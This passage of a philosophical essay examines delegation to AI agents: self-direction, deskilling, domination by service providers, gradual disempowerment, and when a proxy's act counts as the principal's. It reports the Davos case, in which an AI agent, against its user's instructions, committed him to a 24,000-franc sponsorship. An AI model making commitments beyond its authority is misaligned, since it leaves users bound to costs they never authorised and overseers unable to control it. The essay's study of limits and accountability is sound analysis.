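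*Specificationism* (Millgram, 2008) describes Aramis, a transport system in which French public bodies and their main contractor, Matra Transport, invested about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. Travellers would enter a destination and ride there without changing or stopping. Someone who spends hours in traffic might want such a system built at once, but no supplier could have bid on a part because nobody had yet decided what the system would be. The developers had to finish deciding what they wanted as they designed it.

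Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, finds two kinds of means in Aristotle. Some are instruments, such as a cloak for keeping warm, and a cold person knows what warmth is before he looks for a cloak. Others are constituents of an end, because having them is already part of achieving it. Hills, in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, quotes Bernard Williams's example of someone who wants entertainment and has to decide what would make for an entertaining evening. If the person decides on a play, watching it is the entertaining evening rather than a way to bring one about. Ruth's wish to honour Hanna also calls for this second kind of means. A concert would honour Hanna as a lover of music, a book of essays as a scholar and a student fund as a teacher, so in choosing among them Ruth decides what honouring her consists of.

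The argument about ends then runs:

1. Many of the ends that people plan for are indefinite.
2. Nobody can choose means to an indefinite end until someone has made it more definite.
3. To make an end more definite is to choose, in part, what to pursue.
4. People do much of this while they plan, as they compare the things they might do.
5. So whoever plans for an indefinite end partly chooses it.
6. So someone who hands over such planning hands over part of the choice of her end, which reduces her self-direction.

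*The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* attributes to a 1962 paper by Aurel Kolnai the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. The argument doesn't need a claim that strong, since it can allow that looking for a cloak is reasoning about means.

Followers of David Hume doubt that people can reason about final ends at all, partly because such reasoning has no clear criteria of success. Richardson (1994) acknowledges in *Specifying ends* that showing that people deliberate about ends doesn't yet show that they can change them rationally. This dispute makes little difference to delegation. Whether making an end definite is reasoning or just picking, Ruth hands it over, and a choice she didn't make still shapes the memorial.

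A more serious objection is that all plans are partial, as Bratman emphasises, and executives leave most of the details to others without ceasing to be agents. The head of a hospital may tell her staff to shorten waiting times and let them work out how, yet she still has more say over what the hospital does than anyone else in it.

It still matters who fills the gaps in a plan. The hospital head keeps control of her end because her staff come back to her when a detail turns out to matter. If the quickest way to cut waiting times is to turn away patients with complicated illnesses, she has to decide whether that is what she meant. If she signs whatever her staff bring her, they are running the hospital. A good deputy also knows what else she cares about. This matters because, as *Rational Deliberation of Ends* puts it, a person's other ends bear on how best to specify any one of them. Ruth,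 for example, wants to honour Hanna, but she also wants to finish a book this year and stay on good terms with Hanna's family.

The objection shows that people who delegate planning are still agents, but the argument is only that they lose some self-direction. How much they lose depends on how vague their goal was and on whether they get to decide what it left open.

People who hand over planning may also lose a chance to revise their goals. Millgram holds that adults learn what matters from experience, by being disappointed or pleasantly surprised. He went into philosophy expecting to establish lasting results and came to think that there weren't any, but found the attempt worthwhile anyway. If Ruth reads through Hanna's letters for an exhibition, she may discover that she really wants to edit them. She is less likely to discover this if an agent reads the letters and sends her a floor plan.

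This argument applies to anything that makes a person's indefinite end definite without consulting them. A hammer doesn't do this. The route planner in case (b) does it slightly, by ranking trains by duration, and the agent in case (c) does it a great deal. A collaborator who asks Ruth what she most wants people to remember about Hanna may help her settle her end better than she would have alone. The argument is therefore weaker against real collaboration than against silent delegation, even if the silent delegate is called a tool.

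### Fifty projects and three choices

Suppose that without a machine, Ruth has time for any one of five memorial projects, such as an afternoon of talks or a long obituary. Each involves 20 choices, and she makes all of them. With an AI agent, 50 projects become feasible, including a travelling exhibition and a digital edition of the letters. The project that goes ahead involves 40 choices, and she makes three of them.

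Her range, measured in feasible projects, has grown tenfold, but her share of the choices has fallen from 100 per cent to 7.5 per cent. The table shows several ways to combine the figures into a single score.

| Measure | No machine | With the agent | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible projects | 5 | 50 | Agent |
| Choices of her own | 20 | 3 | No machine |
| Her share of the choices | 20/20 = 1 | 3/40 = 0.075 | No machine |
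| Projects plus her own choices | 25 | 53 | Agent |
| Projects times her own choices | 100 | 150 | Agent |
| Projects times her share | 5 | 3.75 | No machine |

The simple total is higher with the machine, but only because it counts one more feasible project as equal to one more choice of Ruth's own. If a choice is worth *w* projects, the totals are 5 + 20*w* without the machine and 50 + 3*w* with it, which are equal when *w* is 45/17, or about 2.65. Above that value, Ruth does better alone, but the example gives no way to determine *w*. Multiplying projects by choices avoids the need for *w*, but the result then depends on whether we use the number of choices she makes or her share of them.

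One problem with the share is that it depends on how finely one divides a task. If 30 of the agent's 37 choices concern paper sizes and file formats, and we decide not to count them, Ruth's share rises from 3 in 40 to 3 in 10, although she has done nothing differently. Another is that it ignores how few decisions may be open to a person. A prisoner who can decide only when to go to sleep, and does, would have a perfect score.

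The same figures can describe very different situations, so no better formula would help. In one version, Ruth decides that there will be an exhibition, that it will present Hanna mainly as a teacher, and that it will cover her long quarrel with the university. The agent chooses the printer, the insurer, the lamps and so on. In another version, the agent makes those three decisions, and Ruth picks the typeface, the opening hour and the wine. In both versions there are 50 feasible projects and Ruth makes 3 of the 40 choices, but she directs the first exhibition and has hardly any part in the second.

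The choices that count most determine what the goal consists of. Some others count because they limit many later choices, such as inviting Hanna's family to be joint hosts, or because they are hard to undo, such as publishing a private letter. A rough test of whether a choice counts is whether Ruth would mind learning that someone had decided it differently. By this test, her three choices in the first version may give her more self-direction than 20 choices about an afternoon of talks that follows her department's usual pattern. If so, she could gain on both measures by using the agent.

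She can't always tell in advance which choices matter, so she can't reliably keep those and hand over the rest. In case (a), the day of her departure for Ghent looked like a detail until she thought of her brother.

### Judgement and practice

Recognising which choices matter is itself a skill, and people may lose it if they seldom use it. This concern applies to habitual delegation, since handing over a single project takes away little practice.

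1. People acquire judgement about what to do, and keep it, by making decisions and living with the results.
2. Someone who regularly hands over planning makes fewer such decisions.
3. So her judgement weakens unless she practises in some other way.
4. She needs that judgement to direct the rest of her life, and to tell whether a machine's plan is any good.
5. So regular delegation reduces her self-direction, even in matters she has kept for herself.

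Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, makes a version of this argument about moral skills. *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, by Green, defines moral deskilling as the loss of skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. Vallor compares it with twentieth-century automation, which reduced the economic value of what machinists and artisans knew. Her examples of moral deskilling involve automated weapons, new media and social robots. She thinks moral skills matter especially because people need them to develop practical wisdom or a good character.

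Suppose Hanna had fallen out with a former student, Emil. If Ruth draws up the guest list herself, she has to think about what Hanna would have wanted, whether Emil has been punished enough, and how the family would feel if he came. An agent might compile the list from Hanna's co-authors and include Emil because he once wrote a paper with her. Ruth then doesn't practise weighing these questions, and she may not notice that they arose.

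The best objection is that delegation frees attention for more important choices. Someone who no longer has to compare insurers has more time to think about Emil. Licklider wanted computers to take over his plotting and calculating for a similar reason. The objection has some historical support, since the automation that devalued old crafts also created new skills in engineering and office work. Vallor herself sees considerable potential for moral "upskilling", though she thinks little of it has been realised so far.

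One reply is that small decisions often prepare people for large ones. The hospital head can judge her staff's plans partly because she once made such plans herself. Charles Ess, looking ahead to 2035, fears that AI systems will reduce people's opportunities to acquire and practise virtues. Someone who has delegated since childhood might have plenty of attention for higher choices but little judgement to bring to them. Another reply is that people can spend the freed time on more delegated projects instead of harder choices. In Vallor's view, current market and cultural forces don't favour the better outcome.

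These replies show that the loss is possible, but not that it is inevitable. Ruth might leave the insurance to the agent, handle the guest list herself, and end up with better judgement than before. *The Battle for Autonomy in the Age of Illusions*, a blog post on a Springer Nature site, similarly distinguishes paying a utility bill, which may as well be automated, from choosing a book or noticing a mistake and remembering it next time. The second premise is therefore the weak one if it covers every kind of planning. It is more plausible for decisions that require weighing one consideration against another, though only measurement can establish how much skill people lose.

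Tools can weaken skills too. Santa Clara University's *Virtue Ethics on the Cusp of Virtual Reality* reports Vallor's view that technology has shaped people's opportunities for moral life since the earliest tools. A driver who relies on satellite navigation may lose his sense of direction, but he still decides whom to visit. A machine that plans his weekends makes some of those decisions for him. However, a collaborator who objects to Ruth's guest list and makes her defend it gives her more practice than she would have had alone. The argument counts against tools in their narrow fields, and more broadly against machines that decide for people, but a collaborator that argues back may be part of the remedy.

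### Depending on someone else's system

A person with excellent judgement can still depend on a service that somebody else controls. Under the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, this dependence matters even if the service never fails her. The account is called republican after an old political tradition, not a party. Its standard example is a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes. The slave still isn't free, because the master could interfere whenever he chose. Pettit has called this idea "freedom as non-domination" since 1997. According to *Digital Domination (2025)*, its defenders wanted to separate unfreedom from interference, since people can be unfree when nobody interferes with them, and interference alone isn't necessarily unjust.

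Applied to AI agents, the argument runs:

1. A person is less free in a choice if someone else can interfere with it at will, whether or not they ever do.
2. A company that runs an AI agent can usually change what the agent does, or withdraw it, without asking its users.
3. So someone whose choices run through such an agent is less free in making them, even if it serves her well.

Suppose Ruth's agent has worked on the exhibition for a year. It holds her correspondence with thirty lenders, the budget and the room plans. The company could triple its price tomorrow, restrict the agent to museums under contract, or tell it to avoid contentious subjects such as Hanna's quarrel with the university. If the company does none of this, Ruth's range and self-direction are as great as they seem, so a critic may deny that she has lost anything.

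A republican would answer that she has them only as long as the company allows it. She may also begin to adjust her behavior. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 143* describes how the possibility of coercion can affect what people do before anyone gives an order. If Ruth leaves out the quarrel because she fears that the agent might stop helping with it, she is already directing herself less, though the company has done nothing.

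The argument also applies to people who don't choose to use an agent. Maas argues in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* that the basic liberties people need to function as equals in society increasingly depend on AI systems, including some that seem fairly harmless. *Freedom in the Digital Age* applies the idea to healthcare, covering both direct users and indirect ones, such as a patient whose doctor consults a system she may never use herself.

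The objection is that everyone already depends on tools and human experts in this way. A surgeon can do what he likes to an unconscious patient, and a bank can close an account. Millgram describes modern society as one where everyone is everyone else's client and relies on specialists whose work they can't assess and whose standards they may not share. If such dependence makes people unfree, Ruth was unfree long before she used an AI agent, and the argument gives her no particular reason to avoid one.

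But the argument is against unchecked power, not dependence as such. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's discussion of Pettit, asymmetries exist in all complex organisations and become a problem when they result in arbitrary power, for example when one party to a contract can rewrite its terms alone. A surgeon answers to a hospital, a licensing body and the courts. Ruth's paper map doesn't change after it is printed. An AI company can change how its agents behave for all its users at once, and the users may be unable to contest or even detect the change. This is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend on circumstances. If Ruth could take her files to a competitor, or if the law required notice and a right of appeal, much of the company's power would be checked.

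Critics also attack the republican standard itself. According to *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, Gerald Gaus objected that it treats barely felt constraints as sources of unfreedom, since somebody could always interfere in some remote situation. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that nobody could meet the standard. To be safe from their government, the people must have enough power to resist it, but they could also use that power to dominate any individual.

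These objections are strongest against an all-or-nothing standard of freedom. The argument about AI agents depends only on a comparative claim: Ruth is less free when more of her choices run through a system someone else controls, and the loss is greater the easier it is for them to change the system and the harder it is for her to leave. Paul's journey to Ghent depends on such a service, so he has a practical reason to care about this whatever he thinks of republicanism.

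The argument applies to tools as well as collaborators. An online route planner exposes its users to its owner's power just as an AI agent does, although an agent that handles more of a person's affairs exposes more of those affairs. A less capable tool on a remote server may expose Ruth more than a very capable agent that runs on her own computer and that nobody else can alter. It is also unclear whether the agent itself could dominate anyone. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) compares his ideal with a related one that involves "having no other individual as master". The agent would be a master in that sense only if it had a will of its own to impose, whereas the company plainly has the power to dominate already.

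### When everyone delegates

Ruth could avoid the company's power by doing the work herself, but this wouldn't protect her from the effects of other people's delegation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power or disobeying anyone. Their argument, reduced to its main steps, is this:

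1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. As AI comes to do more of this work better or more cheaply, firms, states and individuals each have good reason to use it in place of people.
3. When these systems need people less, both ways of keeping them in line with human interests weaken.
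4. The systems won't reliably correct one another, because the same incentives affect all of them and trouble in one spreads to the rest.
5. So people may lose most of their influence over society, even if each decision to delegate was sensible and each machine did as its user asked.

The first premise rests on how much current institutions depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as a partial example of what happens when states need their citizens less. These states live largely on income such as oil revenue, tax their citizens less and can become less responsive to them.

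Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or become richer but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because machines outbid them for land and energy. Early prosperity needn't be reassuring, because in one simplified model wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

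At Ruth's university, the effect would be modest at first. Suppose the administration wants to drop the section on Hanna's quarrel. While the exhibition needs five historians, they can refuse to work on it, and the administration has to negotiate. Once agents can write the panels and deal with the lenders, the administration can go ahead despite the historians' objections. The historians can still object, and each of them may have been glad to give up the work, but they can no longer force the administration to negotiate.

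Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can work against people as well as for them, as when the tobacco industry used its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. This is their answer to the objection that institutions check each other, so that voters could have the state tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. Redistribution may also move the problem elsewhere, because the state has economic power over citizens who live on its payments, and those citizens no longer have the power that comes from funding the state.

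Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out what people would do about it. He considers it technologically deterministic, with feedback that only makes the danger worse and none of the opposition, conflict and changes of attitude that have redirected technologies before. He cites Alex Roland, a historian of war, who says that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Expectations can also change what happens, as when customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Jedlička therefore thinks that the expectation of advanced AI may lead people to cause major upheavals before it arrives.

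Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this. They ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer "not necessarily", because companies that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. They also propose ways to measure and limit the loss of influence, which suggests they don't think resistance is hopeless. Jedlička's criticism is a good reason to think the outcome less likely than they suggest, but it doesn't rule out the mechanism they describe. Strikes, boycotts and refusals to serve work because somebody needs the people who take part, so if the argument is even partly right, resistance will be easier while those people are still needed than afterwards.

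The first premise may exaggerate how much institutions serve people because they need them. Norway earns a lot from oil and is still a democracy, and states look after many people who will never work or pay much tax. A defender can fairly reply that the Norwegian state still depends on Norwegian officials, engineers and soldiers, and that nobody has yet seen a state that could do without all of them. But the argument is about such a state, so it remains untested.

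Unlike the other arguments, this one gives Ruth almost no reason to plan the exhibition herself, since her refusal to hand over the planning would hardly affect the outcome. It does give her a reason to support rules that bind everybody, such as a requirement that humans make certain decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues contrast AI with earlier technologies, which in their view remained tools and left people indispensable to culture. But tools can also take away people's influence, because an obedient machine that serves its owner's ends can replace a worker just as well as one with goals of its own. A collaborator that can't do the job without people leaves them with their influence. Aristotle's self-moving shuttles, for example, were still instruments, but a master craftsman who owned some would have little reason to listen if his servants threatened to leave.

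## When an act done through another counts as one's own

People often say they did something that someone or something else carried out. A minister says that she built a hospital. Ruth could tell a colleague that she had organised her trip to Ghent, and a craftsman whose shuttles wove by themselves would still say that he had made the cloth. Philosophers and lawyers have long tried to explain when such claims are true.

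### The author and the actor

In chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that someone with the right to do a thing can license another person to do it for him, and that the act is then his own. Hobbes calls the person who owns a representative's words and deeds their author, and the representative the actor. He compares authorship with property, since a person can also own goods that someone else holds.

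An agreement that the actor makes binds the author as if the author had made it himself, but only if it falls within the actor's authority. Anyone who deals with an actor without knowing what authority he has therefore does so at his own risk. If the actor only pretended to have authority, the agreement binds the actor, because it has no other author.

Hobbes also discussed things that can't be authors. An overseer may represent a bridge, but the bridge can't authorise him, so his authority has to come from whoever owns or governs it. Guardians likewise represent children, who can't authorise anything until they have the use of reason. In both examples, a person represents a party without reason. An AI agent acting for its user is closer to the reverse case, which Hobbes didn't consider.

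### Spokespersons and lawyers

Philosophers now usually call Hobbes's actor a proxy and his author a principal. Ludwig's *Proxy Agency* (2017) explains how one party's act can count as another's by comparing it to chess, where a piece of wood is the king only because the players treat it as one. A person can also have a function that depends on others accepting it, such as being a judge. Ludwig calls such a function a status role if the person accepts it too and carries it out through her own intentional acts.

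A company's spokesperson has such a role. For her statement to count as the company's announcement, three conditions have to hold:

1. The company authorises her to speak for it and, in the simplest case, gives her the message.
2. She accepts the role and intentionally delivers the message.
3. The audience recognises that she is speaking in that role.

If she tells a friend the same thing over dinner, the company hasn't announced anything. When the conditions hold, the company causes the announcement, and its authorisation is also part of what makes her words an announcement, just as following the rules is part of what makes moving bits of wood a game of chess.

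We sometimes use different words for what a proxy does and what the principal does through her. For example, a lawyer files the papers, but the company files for bankruptcy. Acting by proxy works for acts like announcing and buying, which depend on what people accept as an announcement or a purchase, but many other acts require the person herself. Ludwig notes that nobody can butter her bread by having someone else butter it. Similarly, Ruth can't spend an evening with her brother by sending Marta.

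Proxies often have some freedom. If an investor gives someone a power of attorney to manage his money as she thinks best, he buys whatever shares she buys for him. He intentionally has his investments managed, but only she intentionally buys those particular shares. Similarly, if the AI agent were Ruth's proxy, she would have bought the ticket for the Wednesday flight, though not intentionally.

Someone can act for another person without being her proxy. A court-appointed guardian may sell a child's house in the child's name, but we don't say that the child sold it. According to Ludwig, this is because the child never authorised the guardian, even indirectly.

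### Ordering, causing and benefiting

In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez (2026) analyses an act by proxy as two events, the authorisation and the execution. The principal authorises the proxy by transferring a power she already has, so she can't authorise an estate agent to sell a house she doesn't own. She is the author of what the proxy does within this power, and the proxy is the author of anything done beyond it.

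On this view, ordering an act is different from authorising it. If someone orders Brian to kill Scott and Brian does so, the person who gave the order killed Scott by proxy only in a loose sense, since nobody has the power to authorise a murder. Garcia-Godinez argues that a mafia boss is not a counterexample, because the boss's "authorisation" has no force outside the gang, just as a player who buys a country in a board game owns nothing when the game is over. This argument depends partly on how he defines authorisation, and it doesn't excuse the boss, who is guilty of ordering a murder even if he isn't the author of the killing.

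Causing someone to act isn't authorising her either. If Ruth mentions that the early train is cheap and Marta then books it, Ruth has contributed to the booking, but it is entirely Marta's. Being responsible for the damage something does also doesn't make its acts one's own. A dog's owner may have to pay if the dog bites a neighbour, but Garcia-Godinez says the dog can't be the owner's proxy because the owner can't authorise it to do anything. Someone who only benefits from an act is even further from being its author. The hotel near Ruth's conference gains when the agent chooses a room there, but it has no part in the choice.

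Garcia-Godinez treats employees much like the dog in this respect. An employee provides services under a contract, and the employer owns the results. That seems too sweeping, because many employees also have authority to act for their firms, and Ludwig's examples of proxies include managers who hire people. It is better to decide for each act, rather than for each employee, whether it counts as the firm's own. When a cashier sells a coat, the shop sells it. If she drops a box on a customer's foot, the shop may have to pay for the injury, but it would be odd to say the shop dropped the box.

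Authorship also affects who owes what afterwards. Garcia-Godinez separates blame from the duty to compensate. If an owner sells a defective house through an estate agent and both know about the defect, both deserve blame because each intentionally contributed to the sale. The principal usually owes the compensation if the proxy stayed within her authority, and the proxy owes it if she exceeded it. A principal who failed to supervise the proxy may also have to pay.

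### Whether a machine can be a proxy

Ludwig and Garcia-Godinez both require a proxy to act intentionally and to accept the role. The AI agent that booked Ruth's trip might meet the first requirement if an intention is whatever plays the right part in guiding behaviour, but it is much harder to see how it could meet the second. For Garcia-Godinez, a proxy who accepts the role takes on an obligation to act within the power she has received. The software may write that it would be happy to help, but this doesn't put it under an obligation, and Ruth can't hold it to one. So it isn't a proxy in the full sense, for much the same reason it failed Gilbert's test for being a partner.

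One response is to use "proxy" in a weaker sense. Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* treats artificial agents that can't bear moral responsibility as "moral proxies" for people, meaning that they make decisions on people's behalf and extend their agency. This sense drops the requirement of acceptance but can keep the idea of limited authority, so that Ruth is the author of what the software does within the limits she set. If the software exceeds those limits, Hobbes and Garcia-Godinez would say that the act belongs to the actor or proxy, but this assumes that the actor can answer for it. If the software can't, the act has no author.

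The alternative is to treat the software as an instrument, so that whatever it does, Ruth does by means of it. Ludwig's account can support this too, because he allows mere objects to have functions that depend on acceptance. A letter with the royal seal counts as the king's because people treat it that way, and the seal doesn't have to accept anything. Similarly, travellers and airlines could treat every booking from Ruth's account as hers. Unlike a seal, however, the software chooses what to act on. If it is only an instrument, it can malfunction but can't exceed its authority, so if it bought a flight that Ruth had expressly ruled out, she would still have bought it. She could say only that she did it unintentionally, like the person who alerted a burglar by turning on a light.

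When the software does roughly what its user wanted, the act is hers on both views. Where the views differ, the weaker notion of a proxy seems to describe delegation better, because whether Ruth bought the flight ought to depend on what she asked for. The instrument view better explains why she can't simply disown the purchase and leave the airline to resolve it with the software.

### How courts decide

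Courts have to decide whether a contract binds someone even if philosophers haven't agreed on who made it. Under the common law of agency, which judges developed for human representatives, a principal can become bound by an agent's act in several ways. An agent has *actual authority* to do what the principal has told him to do, or what he can reasonably infer from her instructions. He has *apparent authority* if something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that he may act for her. If a shop puts a man behind its counter and he sells a coat, the shop can't easily cancel the sale on the grounds that it had privately told him not to sell it. A principal can also *ratify* an unauthorised act by accepting it afterwards, once she knows the important facts. She has to accept the whole bargain, so she can't keep a coat the agent bought for her and refuse to pay for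 it.

Under these rules, a principal can be bound by an agreement she did not authorise. If her agent has apparent authority, she can be bound even by an agreement she had forbidden, so she bears some of the risk that Hobbes placed on the outsider.

Courts use a different rule when an employee injures someone after departing from his errand. Yao explains that they distinguish a detour, which is a minor deviation, from a frolic, in which the employee abandons the errand for purposes of his own. A delivery driver who goes two streets out of his way for coffee is on a detour. If he drives to the seaside for the afternoon, he is on a frolic, and his employer is normally not liable if he has an accident there. Yao suggests treating an AI agent as on a frolic when it replaces its user's goal with another. Because software can't be held liable as a driver can, Yao would make its developer liable.

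U.S. legislators dealt with automated contracts long before today's systems existed. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without review by a person. Under section 14, reproduced in Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human being. Other law determines the terms.

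The drafters had simple systems in mind, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts and a supplier's computer that confirms the order, both within limits set in advance. They wrote in their commentary that an electronic agent is a tool, and that the person who uses it is generally responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own. But they foresaw that programs might one day learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

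Under Section 14, a party can't escape a contract just because no human read it, but that doesn't mean every message an AI agent sends binds its user. The Act covers only parties who have agreed to deal electronically, and it leaves other law to determine whether a record is attributable to a particular person. A court would still have to ask what the user set up and what the other side could reasonably believe, though it could answer both questions without deciding whether the software has intentions.

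### The sponsorship in Davos

The Davos case, used earlier as an example of joint planning, shows how far these answers can differ. According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a tiny technology company in San Francisco, had asked an agent to arrange a speech at the World Economic Forum. In January, the agent negotiated overnight with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about 31,000 dollars.

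Heyneman couldn't pay, and when he told the organisers, they threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros just to attend. The table gives two verdicts on each act, one if the agent was his proxy in the weaker sense and one if it was his instrument.

| Act | Agent as proxy | Agent as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to people connected with the forum | His, though he didn't intend each message | His, though he didn't intend each message |
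| Negotiating with the businessman | His, if asking for a slot includes bargaining for one | His |
| Agreeing to pay 24,000 francs | Not his, because he hadn't authorised it | His, but unintentional |
| Paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend | His own act | His own act |

The Star reports that the agent went against his original instructions, though it doesn't quote them. If he had told it not to spend money, it had no actual authority to agree to the sponsorship. If he hadn't mentioned money, the businessman could argue that speaking slots often cost something and that authority to arrange one includes authority to pay. But a request for a speech is a weak basis for a commitment of this size. On the facts reported, the sponsorship wasn't his act in Hobbes's sense or in Garcia-Godinez's.

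That doesn't settle whether he owed the money. Apparent authority depends on what Heyneman had done to make the businessman believe that the agent could commit him. He had let it write to strangers on his behalf, which shows that it could make contact for him but hardly that it could spend 24,000 francs. The answer might be different if the messages looked as if Heyneman had typed them himself. The businessman would have had no reason to ask about authority, because he wouldn't have known that he was dealing with a representative. Ludwig's third condition, that the audience recognise the proxy as a proxy, would also fail. Such a case is closer to the misuse of a seal than to a spokesperson exceeding their authority, and a court might well protect someone who had relied on the messages in good faith.

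Heyneman doesn't seem to have ratified the agreement, since he told the organisers that he couldn't pay. Paying to attend looks like a separate, much cheaper agreement. He would have ratified the sponsorship if he had known its terms and taken a speaking slot that came with it, because he couldn't have kept the slot while refusing to pay for the sponsorship.

Yao applies the test for independent contractors to the case. A client who specifies only a result and leaves the means to the contractor is generally not liable for harm that the contractor's methods cause. Heyneman asked for a result and the agent chose the means, so Yao would look first to the company that let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. Heyneman would bear part of the fault if he had knowingly given the agent a general power to make contracts or payments. This divides the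 loss reasonably, but it doesn't show whether there was a contract. A lawyer in private practice is also an independent contractor, and she can still bind her client to a settlement if he has authorised her to.

Some of what happened in Davos was Heyneman's doing on any theory. During his stay he left a gadget, built by his company, in a hotel lobby, and the police briefly arrested him while they worked out whether it was dangerous. He didn't mean to alarm anybody, but he left the gadget there himself rather than acting through a proxy.

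### Setting limits in advance

Most of the uncertainty would disappear if users stated more exactly what their agents may do. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, Adam Schiavi, a physician and bioethicist at Johns Hopkins, proposes that every agent have an "authority envelope" that specifies what it may do, to whom, with what data and for what purposes, and when it must stop or ask. Permission to "use email" would be too vague. An envelope for Heyneman's agent might have let it write to people connected with the forum and propose meetings, but required it to stop when someone mentioned a price.

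Schiavi adds that a publicly named person should authorise the envelope and have an absolute right to switch the agent off. Others should be able to trace each of the agent's acts to that person, who remains answerable even if the agent becomes able to act outside the envelope. Hobbes and Garcia-Godinez instead hold the representative responsible for an unauthorised act. Schiavi's rule makes sense for machines, since otherwise nobody would answer for such acts. Under his rule, the envelope limits what the agent may do more than it limits its owner's responsibility.

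Andrew Lee, whose company Shortwave built the software that Heyneman used, suggests letting an agent draft any number of emails but send none without checking with the user first. That would have prevented the sponsorship, but it would also have stopped the agent from contacting anyone while Heyneman slept, which was much of the reason for using it. Yao's proposal would preserve more of that benefit, because the agent would stop for confirmation only before high-risk acts, such as a major payment. Users could relax these checks, but a setting such as "send replies autonomously" wouldn't give the agent permission to make up damaging claims about someone.

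A private limit on what an agent may do doesn't help the person dealing with it. The businessman in Switzerland couldn't have known about a spending cap that only Heyneman and the software had access to. If the agent had stated in its messages that it was an automated assistant with no power to agree to payments, he would have had little reason to rely on its promise. Hobbes's rule that outsiders deal with an actor at their own risk is much fairer when they can find out what authority the actor has.

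### Whose proxy is it?

So far the principal has been the user. Thoma argues that it is often unclear whom an artificial agent should act for, because it also carries out decisions that its designers made for all its users at once. She calls this the moral proxy problem, and shows that what the agent ought to do can depend on whom it acts for.

Suppose an automated rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody, so the expected number of lives saved is 1.5. A system that maximises expected lives saved will always choose the gamble. Thoma thinks that many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. The certain rescue looks better still if the chance of saving three is only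 34 per cent, although the gamble's expected number, 1.02, is still slightly higher.

A designer might instead have to set one policy for a hundred separate emergencies like the original one. Always choosing the certain rescue saves exactly 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, and saves fewer than 100 only if the gamble fails at least 67 times. Thoma puts the chance of this below 0.5 per cent, and an exact calculation gives about 0.04 per cent. From the designer's position, always choosing the certain rescue seems far too cautious. So a machine acting as the designer's proxy should gamble every time, even though one acting as the coordinator's proxy may sometimes have to choose the certain rescue. Thoma concludes that engineers can't avoid the problem by treating the machine as a proxy for both, since they have to program it one way or the other.

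The designer's argument depends on how many decisions the policy covers. With a 34 per cent chance of success, a hundred gambles would save fewer than 100 people nearly half the time, so the policy would need to cover many more decisions before gambling became the obvious choice. Thoma allows for this, since she claims only that the risky policy is almost certain to do better over enough independent repetitions.

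She finds serious problems whether machines act for their users or for their designers. People reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept, which is a reason to let users choose, for instance through adjustable settings. But if many users choose caution, more people will almost certainly die overall. Acting for the designers avoids those deaths, but it gives companies or governments control over decisions that individuals used to make separately, and it makes machines act in ways that their users would reject even after careful thought.

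Ruth's stakes are lower, but she has the same problem. A company that books millions of trips might accept an eleven-minute change in Brussels because most travellers make the connection and save money. Ruth has one talk to give and would rather pay nine euros more for the earlier train. If her agent follows the company's policy, it buys the ticket in her name but takes a risk that the company, rather than Ruth, judged acceptable. The company could reply that she authorised the policy when she signed up. Ludwig holds that people who join an organisation can authorise arrangements they know little about, just as they can accept a contract without reading the fine print. That may make Ruth the buyer of the ticket, but it is a poor reason to say that the decision to risk missing her talk was hers.

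## How much control and understanding an author needs

Ruth may authorise what a company's software does by agreeing to the company's terms, but that doesn't make every decision the software takes her own. Philosophers have suggested that to be the author of a decision, she might have to set the goal, know what she is doing, be able to intervene, work through something that responds to her reasons, or endorse what moves her to act. Each suggestion is plausible in some cases and fails in others.

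### Setting the end

A thief gets into Ruth's account and has the AI agent book him a weekend in Ibiza. The agent uses her name and her card, as it did for Ghent, but nobody would say Ruth booked the trip, because it serves none of her goals.

Suppose a town council commissions a portrait of a former mayor. The council sets the goal, but the painter, not the council, is the author of the picture. So setting the goal is neither necessary nor sufficient for authorship.

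A weaker condition works better, requiring only that the end be the author's own, whoever thought of it first. The painter meets it because she adopted the council's end when she took the job. Ruth is still not an author of the thief's weekend. The condition leaves open how definite the end must be, and, as the argument about planning and ends showed, whoever makes a vague end definite has chosen part of it. A council that asks for "something for the entrance hall" has less claim to the result than one that names the mayor, the pose and the robes.

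### Knowing what one is doing

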